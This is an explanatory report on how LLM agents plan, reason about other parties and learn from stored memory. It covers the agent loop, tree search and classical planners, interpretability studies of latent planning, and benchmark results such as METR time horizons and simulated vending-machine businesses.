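# Planning, social reasoning and learning from past interactions in LLM agents

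## What an LLM agent is, and where planning, social reasoning and memory fit in

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends or someone stops it. The action may be a web search, a line of code, an email or a purchase. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent carries on by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between models, which only respond to specific input, and agents, which have a degree of autonomy. Some companies already let agents run small businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do this, describes seven vending machines it had installed in the offices of AI firms in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents decided what to stock, what to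 charge and which suppliers to use.

An agent in that position has to plan, which means choosing actions now by their expected later consequences. It deals with suppliers and customers, so it also needs some theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. The term comes from psychology, but when applied to a language model it describes behaviour and does not imply inner experience. The agent also does better if it can learn from its past dealings. It isn't obvious that a program that predicts text can do any of this, so it helps to know what the model does and what the software around it adds.

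### The model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". They limit the vocabulary to four words, and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The starting text is called the prompt. Developers usually begin it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see.

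Picking a token normally means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature, written $\tau$, controls how much chance enters. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the probabilities follow from the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the four words have the probabilities just given. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At $\tau = 10$ the four probabilities are almost equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Developers seldom want that, because such text tends to be bland and repetitive. Some can no longer choose the temperature, because Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores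 any value they set, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Because sampling is random, an agent that receives the same task twice may word its first email differently. The reply may then differ too, and the two runs diverge from there.

Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only the information in its context window while writing. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, counts the system prompt, all earlier messages, the results of actions and the model's own output towards the limit, which is one million tokens for the company's recent Claude models. Accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. A busy agent can also outgrow the window. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000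 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. That would fill at least sixty windows, so for most of the year the model works without most of its own history in context.

Current agents mostly run on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, or "thinking", before they answer. This began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that a model did much better at school arithmetic problems if the examples in its prompt showed the working as well as the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 16% to 47% correct on one well-known set of problems. Developers later trained models to write out their working. In one common method, the model attempts a problem several times, a checking program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. According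 to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn that model's thinking off.

### The loop

A language model retains nothing between calls; van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer. If a task on Tuesday depends on what a supplier promised on Monday, Tuesday's prompt must include the promise. In an agent, the scaffold puts it there. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its actions and stores its records. Some writers, including van Duijn and colleagues, call it the harness. The model outputs only text, so when that text contains a correctly formed request to send an email or place an order, the scaffold carries out the request and reports back what happened.

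Two lines of notation, adapted from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, and from *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), capture one turn of the loop:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid g, o_t, M_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, which in *Vending-Bench 2* is the largest possible bank balance at the end of the year. The observation $o_t$ is whatever reaches the agent at step $t$, such as a new email or an error message. $M_t$ is the agent's memory at that step, and $a_t$ is its action. The model, $\pi_\theta$, gives each possible action a probability, and $\theta$ is its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the action is sampled according to these probabilities. In the second line, the update rule $U$ produces the new memory from the old memory, the action and the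 observation that followed. Designs of $U$ differ a good deal. Some simply add an entry to a log, while others call the model again to write a summary or a lesson.

An agent described this way consists of two rules, one for choosing actions and one for remembering, and changing either can change what it does. The notation leaves out some detail. $M_t$ soon grows too large for the context window, so the scaffold usually retrieves a part of it, $m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M_t, o_t)$, and the model reads only that part. A stored record that is never retrieved has no influence on the action. A reasoning model also samples its action in two stages, as *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes. It first samples a reasoning trace $y_t$, then samples the action given the trace and the rest of its input. The trace lets the agent compare actions before choosing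 one. Scaffolds used to supply much of this structure through prompts, but the survey *LLM Agents* (2026) finds that trained reasoning is replacing prompting and that functions of the scaffold are moving into the models.

An agent never sees its whole situation. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats each observation as a partial view of an underlying state $s_t$, which in a business includes the stock in a supplier's warehouse and what the supplier intends to do. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. An ideal agent would use the full history $h_t$ to compute a belief $b_t$, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Real agents often keep a summary $m$ instead of the history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the belief based on the full history, $P(s \mid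 h)$, from the belief based on the summary, $P(s \mid m)$. Once a detail is lost from the summary, it can no longer affect what the agent believes.

Planning is part of choosing $a_t$. An agent plans to the extent that it picks an action based on what it expects to happen at later steps, whether it does so in its reasoning trace or through a separate search over simulated futures. Theory of mind supplies one of the forecasts that the plan needs, because the next observation is often another party's reply, which depends on what that party believes and wants. Learning from past interactions happens in $U$, and helps when retrieval returns the right record. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) adds that an agent must use both the relevant information it has kept and its forecasts of its actions' effects when it chooses an action, because it can have both without using them.

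### A supplier who may be lying

Andon Labs deliberately included dishonest suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, some advertise one thing and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. An invented example shows what an agent has to do to deal with them.

Suppose the agent needs 100 cans of cola this week and will sell them at 2 dollars each. Its regular supplier charges 1.30 dollars a can and always delivers, for a certain profit of 70 dollars. Another supplier, from whom the agent has never bought, offers cans at 90 cents, wants payment in advance, and writes that the price holds today only. If this supplier is honest, the agent makes 110 dollars. If not, no cans arrive and the agent loses the 90 dollars it paid. With $p$ for the probability that the supplier is honest, the expected profit is

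$$110p - 90(1-p) = 200p - 90,$$

which beats 70 dollars only if $p$ is above 0.8. The decision about cola has become a judgement about somebody's intentions. If nine suppliers in ten are honest and the agent knows nothing more, $p$ is 0.9, the expected profit is 90 dollars, and the cheap offer looks better.

Now give the agent a memory. Last month the same supplier sent it a "today only" offer and then repeated the offer a week later. Say that one honest supplier in ten does this sort of thing, and one dishonest supplier in two. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

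$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

The expected profit drops to about 39 dollars, so the regular supplier is now the better option. One line in the interaction record, the stored log of what the agent saw and did, reverses the choice if the scaffold retrieves it.

The agent can do better than either option if it plans beyond this week. It can buy 10 cans from the new supplier as a trial and the other 90 from the regular one. Its expected profit this week is then about 67 dollars, 3 dollars less than if it buys all 100 from the regular supplier. But if the trial cans arrive and show that the new supplier is honest, the agent can switch and save 40 dollars in every later week. The probability of this is 0.64, so the expected saving is about 26 dollars a week. The agent also has to record the result in its memory so that it can use it when choosing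 a supplier later.

But a dishonest supplier who suspects that the small order is a trial has every reason to deliver it promptly, then take the money for the first large order and deliver nothing. To decide how far to trust a supplier who has delivered ten cans of cola, the agent must estimate what the supplier believes about the agent's intentions. Players of Diplomacy, a board game in which people negotiate privately and often break their promises, face the same problem every turn, which is one reason researchers have built agents to play it.

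An LLM agent does not have to do this arithmetic. It reads the emails and the retrieved note as text, writes some reasoning, and issues an order. The calculation provides a standard for judging that order, and experiments are needed to find out how close agents come to it.

### Learning without changing the model

Experience can change an agent in two ways. Weight learning changes $\theta$. Training adjusts the model's weights so that some outputs become more likely, which affects every program that runs on the new version. In-prompt learning changes what the model reads and leaves $\theta$ as it was. Jurafsky and Martin use the established term, in-context learning, and stress that only the context and the resulting activity inside the network change. For example, a prompt with three French words and their English equivalents makes a model more likely to translate a fourth French word correctly.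 The note about the "today only" offer affects the purchasing agent in the same way.

In-prompt learning is fast, because a lesson written at one step can guide the next. Retraining is usually too slow for that, as van Duijn and colleagues observe. But in-prompt learning is fragile, because the model loses the lesson as soon as the scaffold stops putting it in the prompt. Its effects are also local, so two agents that run on the same model with different records may treat the same supplier differently. Anyone can open the store and read or delete a note, which nobody can do with a single belief spread over billions of weights. However, reading a note isn't enough to know what the model will do with it.

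The two are not fully separate, because developers also collect agents' records and train new models on them, which puts the experience into the weights. But the usual design keeps the model fixed while the agent works, and Luo and colleagues define agent memory as an external store that links a model's frozen knowledge to a changing environment. The rest of this report is mainly about this kind of learning, which happens through $M_t$ while $\theta$ stays fixed.

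It also makes an agent unlike most software. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast ordinary programs, which follow pre-set instructions, with LLM agents, which are less predictable. Random sampling accounts for some of this unpredictability, but without it an agent's actions would still depend on $o_t$ and $M_t$, that is, on emails that strangers have yet to write and on notes the agent has yet to make about them. The designers choose the goal, the model and the scaffold, and they can test the agent with its current memory, but they cannot list the memories it will have after a year.

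That dependence also makes such an agent useful. An agent that can plan, read other people's intentions and remember how things turned out may cope with the supplier with the recurring one-day offer, even though nobody wrote a rule for him. But each of these abilities lets something the designers did not specify, such as a forecast, a guess about a stranger or an old note, determine what the agent does next. The question is therefore to what extent improving planning, social reasoning and memory makes agents harder to predict as well as more useful, first when one agent works alone and then when many deal with each other.

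## How agents plan, from step-by-step choice to search

An agent that buys 10 cans of cola as a test gives up a little profit this week for the chance of a larger profit later. To plan this, the agent has to connect the small order with the later profit. It may do so in a sentence of its reasoning, with a list of steps written in advance, by searching through possible futures, or by calling a separate planning program.

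### Thinking between actions

The simplest method lets the model write a thought before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, introduced this method. At every step, the agent chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of actions the environment accepts and $L$ is the set of all texts, which serve as thoughts. A thought doesn't change the environment or get a reply from it, but it is added to the context, so the next choice depends on it. The prompt also contains a few examples of similar tasks, with thoughts and actions written by people.

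The team tested this on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the agent types commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Google's PaLM-540B model completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six sets of examples, but averaged 57% across all six, so its success depended a good deal on the examples. With the thoughts deleted from the examples, its best result was 45%. In one game, the version without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

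ReAct agents often fail by repeating the same steps. Yao and colleagues examined failed attempts at trivia questions that required Wikipedia searches, and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They attributed another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. ReAct does not require the model to compare possible actions before it acts.

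*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. In its experiments, the gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the method. Current reasoning models write thoughts without such examples, so the criticism applies more to the 2022 result than to today's agents.

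### Plans written in advance, and sub-goals

Alternatively, the model can read the goal and the current situation and write out all the steps for the scaffold to carry out. One call to the model then covers many actions, and a person can check the list before anything happens. This works badly when an early step doesn't go as predicted. If the plan is to order cola on Monday, restock on Thursday and cut the price on Friday, and no cans arrive, the rest of the plan is useless. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that an agent committed to a full sequence carries its early errors of judgement through all the later steps. The usual remedy is to plan again after each action, which requires more calls.

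Splitting a goal into sub-goals gives the agent a nearer target. In ReAct's household examples, the agent's thoughts divide the task into parts, note which parts are finished, and name the next one. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to describing the surroundings and what remained to be done, the best result fell from 71% to 53%, and the agent often misjudged whether a sub-goal was finished or which one came next. An agent can also meet a badly chosen sub-goal and still miss the goal. For example, an agent told to find the cheapest cola succeeds by choosing the dishonest supplier. Richelieu, a Diplomacy-playing agent described in a later section, also uses sub-goals.

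### Searching a tree of possible futures

Tree search compares actions before the agent takes one. The root of the tree is the present state, and each branch is a candidate action that leads to a forecast of the next state, where the agent can consider further actions. The language model can propose the actions, forecast their results and score the outcomes. Wang and colleagues describe several such systems. Tree of Thoughts lets a model follow several lines of reasoning and backtrack from poor ones. Reasoning via Planning uses the model's own knowledge of the world to forecast states, and Language Agent Tree Search adds feedback from the environment and the model's reflections on it.

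The last two use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree through repeated simulations. At each state $s$ the simulation follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The constant $c$ controls how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. With $c = 1.4$ and ten visits to the state, an action tried nine times with an average of 0.6 scores about 1.27, while one tried once with an average of 0.5 scores about 2.00, so the next simulation tries the second action. When a simulation ends, its result updates the average of every action along the path.

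The number of possible futures grows quickly with each step. Eight candidate actions at each of three steps make 512 futures, so these methods sample some of them and ignore the rest. The result is only as good as the forecasts and scores, which come from a model that may be wrong about both. The search also has to take place in a simulation or in an environment that the program can reset, because an agent can't undo a real action such as emailing a supplier.

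### Translating the task for a classical planner

Long before language models, AI researchers wrote planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planner reads the task in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, the conditions each requires and the changes each makes. In a block-stacking puzzle, the action "stack x on y" might require that the agent holds x and that nothing lies on y. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Writing these files takes expertise, so researchers have used language models to write them.

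La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automate the whole process in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. A model turns a plain-language description into a structured summary, then into PDDL. A planner looks for a solution, and a checking program reports errors. In another call, the model reads the reports and chooses a repair, such as fixing the syntax or restoring a missing constraint, for up to four rounds. Finally, a model translates the plan back into plain language. They tested the system on PlanBench, whose planning problems include moving goods between depots and stacking blocks, the latter with disguised names. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

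| PlanBench task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The planner greatly improves GPT-5.4's results but makes no real difference to Gemini-3-flash, which solves about 97% of the problems without it. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner are surprising, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% on the same tasks without help. The low scores may be due more to how the team ran GPT-5.4, for instance with little reasoning, than to a limit on its ability.

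A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem in the file. If the translation leaves out a constraint, the plan can be formally correct and still fail. Translation can therefore lower an agent's success rate. On hard levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it cut Gemini-2.5-flash's success rate from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash's from 76% to 68%, but raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. On scheduling and travel problems, GPT-5.4 gained about two points in one task and lost a few in two others. These small differences mean little because GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its scores for the same set of answers varied by up to 12 points. The method also requires someone to write down the task's rules, which isn't possible in PDDL when the task depends on whether a stranger will keep a promise.

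### The argument that reasoning is not planning

Wang and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning has a basic flaw, which better reasoning will not repair. They treat an agent that reasons from step to step as following a greedy policy, one that takes whichever action scores best right now:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat r(s,a,s'), \qquad s' = T(s,a).$$

Here $a$ ranges over the actions available in state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\hat r$ scores that single step. The agent aims for a high total over all $H$ steps of the task. The proofs use a more general local score, $\hat u(s,a)$, such as the plausibility the model assigns to an action, and do not assume that it reflects anything that happens later.

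Looking ahead can change which action an agent chooses. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 now and 0 later, while action B gives 0 now and 10 later. A greedy agent compares only the immediate rewards, so it takes A and ends with 1. An agent that simulates one step further compares the totals, $1 + 0 = 1$ and $0 + 10 = 10$, so it takes B and ends with 10.

The first proposition generalises the trap. Whenever the local score ranks one action above another, then for any $M$ there is an environment of two or more steps in which the greedy policy gets no reward and the best policy gets at least $M$. The proof places the reward after the lower-scoring action.

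The second proposition extends this to beam search, which keeps only the partial plans with the highest total scores, up to a fixed number called the beam width. In the example, a beam of width 2 would keep both A and B and find the 10 at the next step. But if there are three actions like A, they push B out of the beam before its reward appears. The same happens with a beam of any width if there are enough actions like A.

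According to the third proposition, lookahead escapes the trap. There are environments where every policy based only on local scores earns nothing, while a policy that simulates one step ahead achieves the best possible return. "One step" here means one step beyond the action itself, so the policy adds two rewards. Lookahead has its own horizon, though. If the 10 arrives one step later still, the same agent compares 1 with 0 and takes A again. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that adds up $k$ rewards in a task of $H$ steps loses at least

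$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. With $H = 31$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the loss is at least 10 for $k = 2$ and 5 for $k = 5$.

To test whether agents fall into such traps, Wang and colleagues had them answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" or "born in" connect people, places and things. They gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer. They counted a first action as a myopic trap if it ranked near the top on the local score but put the answer out of reach or much further away, while another first action kept a valid path open. The greedy agent chose a trap at the first step in 55.6% of cases, beam search in 71.9%, and an agent with a short lookahead in 23.6%. After its first mistake, the greedy agent reached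 the answer 5.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the agent with lookahead. When the researchers forced a correct first action, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

### FLARE

The proposed remedy is FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), a form of Monte Carlo tree search. At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. The model then compares whole simulated paths and scores each one, and FLARE adds that score to the average for every action on the path. The agent takes only the action with the highest average, observes the new state, and searches again. In the example, the paths through A return 1 and those through B return 10, so the agent takes B. It can still change course afterwards if the forecast of 10 begins to look wrong.

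On one set of graph questions, average accuracy across four models and two agent designs was 59.8% with greedy choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with short lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE. In one design, LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 73.9%, compared with 68.6% for the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice. Replanning also seems to matter. In ALFWorld, a tree search that committed to its full plan completed 73.5% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for FLARE, which replans. On the graph questions, the remaining failures were more often loops and early stopping than bad first moves.

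FLARE requires that the result of each action be known or at least possible to simulate. The knowledge graph provides these results exactly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study environments with chance events or hidden information, both of which are common in business. In a business, $T(s,a)$ would have to include a guess at the supplier's reply.

### What the score already contains

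The propositions are correct, but they fix the score first and choose the environment afterwards. Whether a greedy agent does badly in the environments it actually meets depends on its score. Suppose the score equals the long-run value of each action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \hat r(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'), \qquad s' = T(s,a).$$

If each option's score equals its long-run value, greedy choice is optimal. In the example, the scores become 1 for A and 10 for B, and the agent takes B without simulating anything. A language model's scores may well reflect some long-run value, since the model has learned from text by people who planned, and often from training that rewarded whole successful attempts. A model trained on many accounts of advance-payment fraud may rank the 90-cent cola low before any search. But no score learned from past cases will be right in every new one, and a search can catch some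 of the errors.

The experiments leave the same question open. The researchers built their greedy agent to pick actions by local score and defined a trap as having a high local score, so the agent was bound to fall into many traps. The diagnosis mostly used LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the main comparison added LLaMA 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. None of these is a reasoning model. In ALFWorld, the comparison did include an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting, which scored 77.4%. FLARE's lead over it was about one task out of 200. Such a small lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that better reasoning cannot replace explicit search.

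### Whether models look ahead by themselves

A reasoning model could run a search inside its own written reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such searches in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. From each trace they extracted a tree of the moves and replies the model considered. Models with larger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more when it ran with higher reasoning effort. The number of first moves a model considered predicted winning, and search depth did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for that number. On average the models looked 1.8 moves ahead. Earlier work, using a different method, estimated that people look four to six moves ahead.

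The models also made little use of the deeper positions they analyzed. For every model, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted its choices better than one that passed values back from deeper positions. The researchers then cut paragraphs from the traces of three models and let each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and also restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The longest lines of play in such a trace are therefore of little help in predicting the next move.

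This partly supports Wang and colleagues, since these reasoning models do choose greedily. But the score that best explains their choices counts threats on the board, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square open, so even a greedy choice takes some account of what comes next. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring moves far ahead may be sensible if the model's forecasts become unreliable at that depth. They studied only one game and had to leave out the leading closed models, because their makers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

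A model might also look ahead in its internal activity, which no trace records. In the best-known evidence, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to write such a line. A model can improvise, producing one word after another and finding a rhyme at the end, or it can choose "rabbit" first and write towards it. Haiku chose "rabbit" first. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of internal activity that correspond to those words) were active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a different line.

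In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it. One test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was reliably right when the answer was "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The researchers could often steer the larger models towards a new rhyme, but this did not make the preceding words lead up to it any better.

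A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity of several large models at the end of a couplet's first line. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they kept drawing on the first line's last word as they wrote.

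Planning for a rhyme about eight tokens away requires looking much less far ahead than planning for a supplier's behaviour next month. Still, when a model chooses "an", its local score depends on a later step, and the greedy argument leaves out this dependence. The amount of such planning seems to vary with a model's size and family. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a feature for one rhyme is active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, while its counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B is not. Most of the myopic-trap experiments also used Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models trained to reason may fall into fewer traps than those experiments suggest.

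## How well agents plan in puzzles, software work and simulated businesses

In tests, larger models plan much better on some tasks than on others. The best models now match specialised planning programs on formal puzzles and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person several working days. But when they run a simulated business for a year, they still earn much less than people do.

### Formal puzzles

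For several years, researchers who tested language models on planning problems concluded that the models could not plan. Early models failed even simple tasks, and they solved almost none when random strings replaced meaningful names such as "stack". This suggested that they relied more on familiar wording than on the rules of the problem.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on harder problems, and they added newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks for each to reduce the chance that the tasks had appeared in training data. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They had to write the whole plan without tools, and a program checked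 whether each plan was valid. The block-stacking puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, which is 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner. Scrambling every name, which makes no difference to a classical planner, reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total to 231, GPT-5's to 152 and GPT-4.1's to zero.

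| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
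| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini solves slightly more tasks than the planner overall, but the gap varies widely by domain. It solves 36 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined, and 15 fewer in Rovers. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models do especially well where the same patterns of action repeat. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers from scratch. A method like this produces a very long plan with little search. That may be how models can write valid plans of more than 200 steps (one GPT-5 plan for the lift tasks had 1,729) even though reasoning models looked fewer than two moves ahead in four-in-a-row.

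Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised puzzles from Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the scrambled names, so solutions it had seen in training may have helped there. It never recognised the other four domains. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group of four domains, so recognition can't explain much of the result.

The models need much more hardware than the classical planners. The planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

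### Software and research tasks

Software work is less tidy than a PDDL puzzle, since an agent has to find out how a program behaves by running it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures performance on such work as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

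$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent needs to know what it has already tried. Success therefore requires some planning as well as knowledge and programming skill, and the time horizon does not measure these separately.

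In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

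The exact values are uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer, so the suite could not measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why the harder tasks in the November update matter.

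The human completion times are another source of error, because METR treats them as exact although some come from a few attempts and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

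Some doublings of a model's time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

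### Work that is harder to check

Programs can score METR's main tasks automatically, which also makes such tasks easy to train on. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

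METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved at designing tests. METR now places newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

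Companies' internal figures show how agents perform on real work rather than prepared tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied considerably by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

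If agents complete about half of all two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, their time horizon there is roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI but 26.7 hours for the best models when he estimates it from their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. The second estimate is probably much too high, because METR's 27 hours is for only 50% success. Even without that estimate, a large gap remains.

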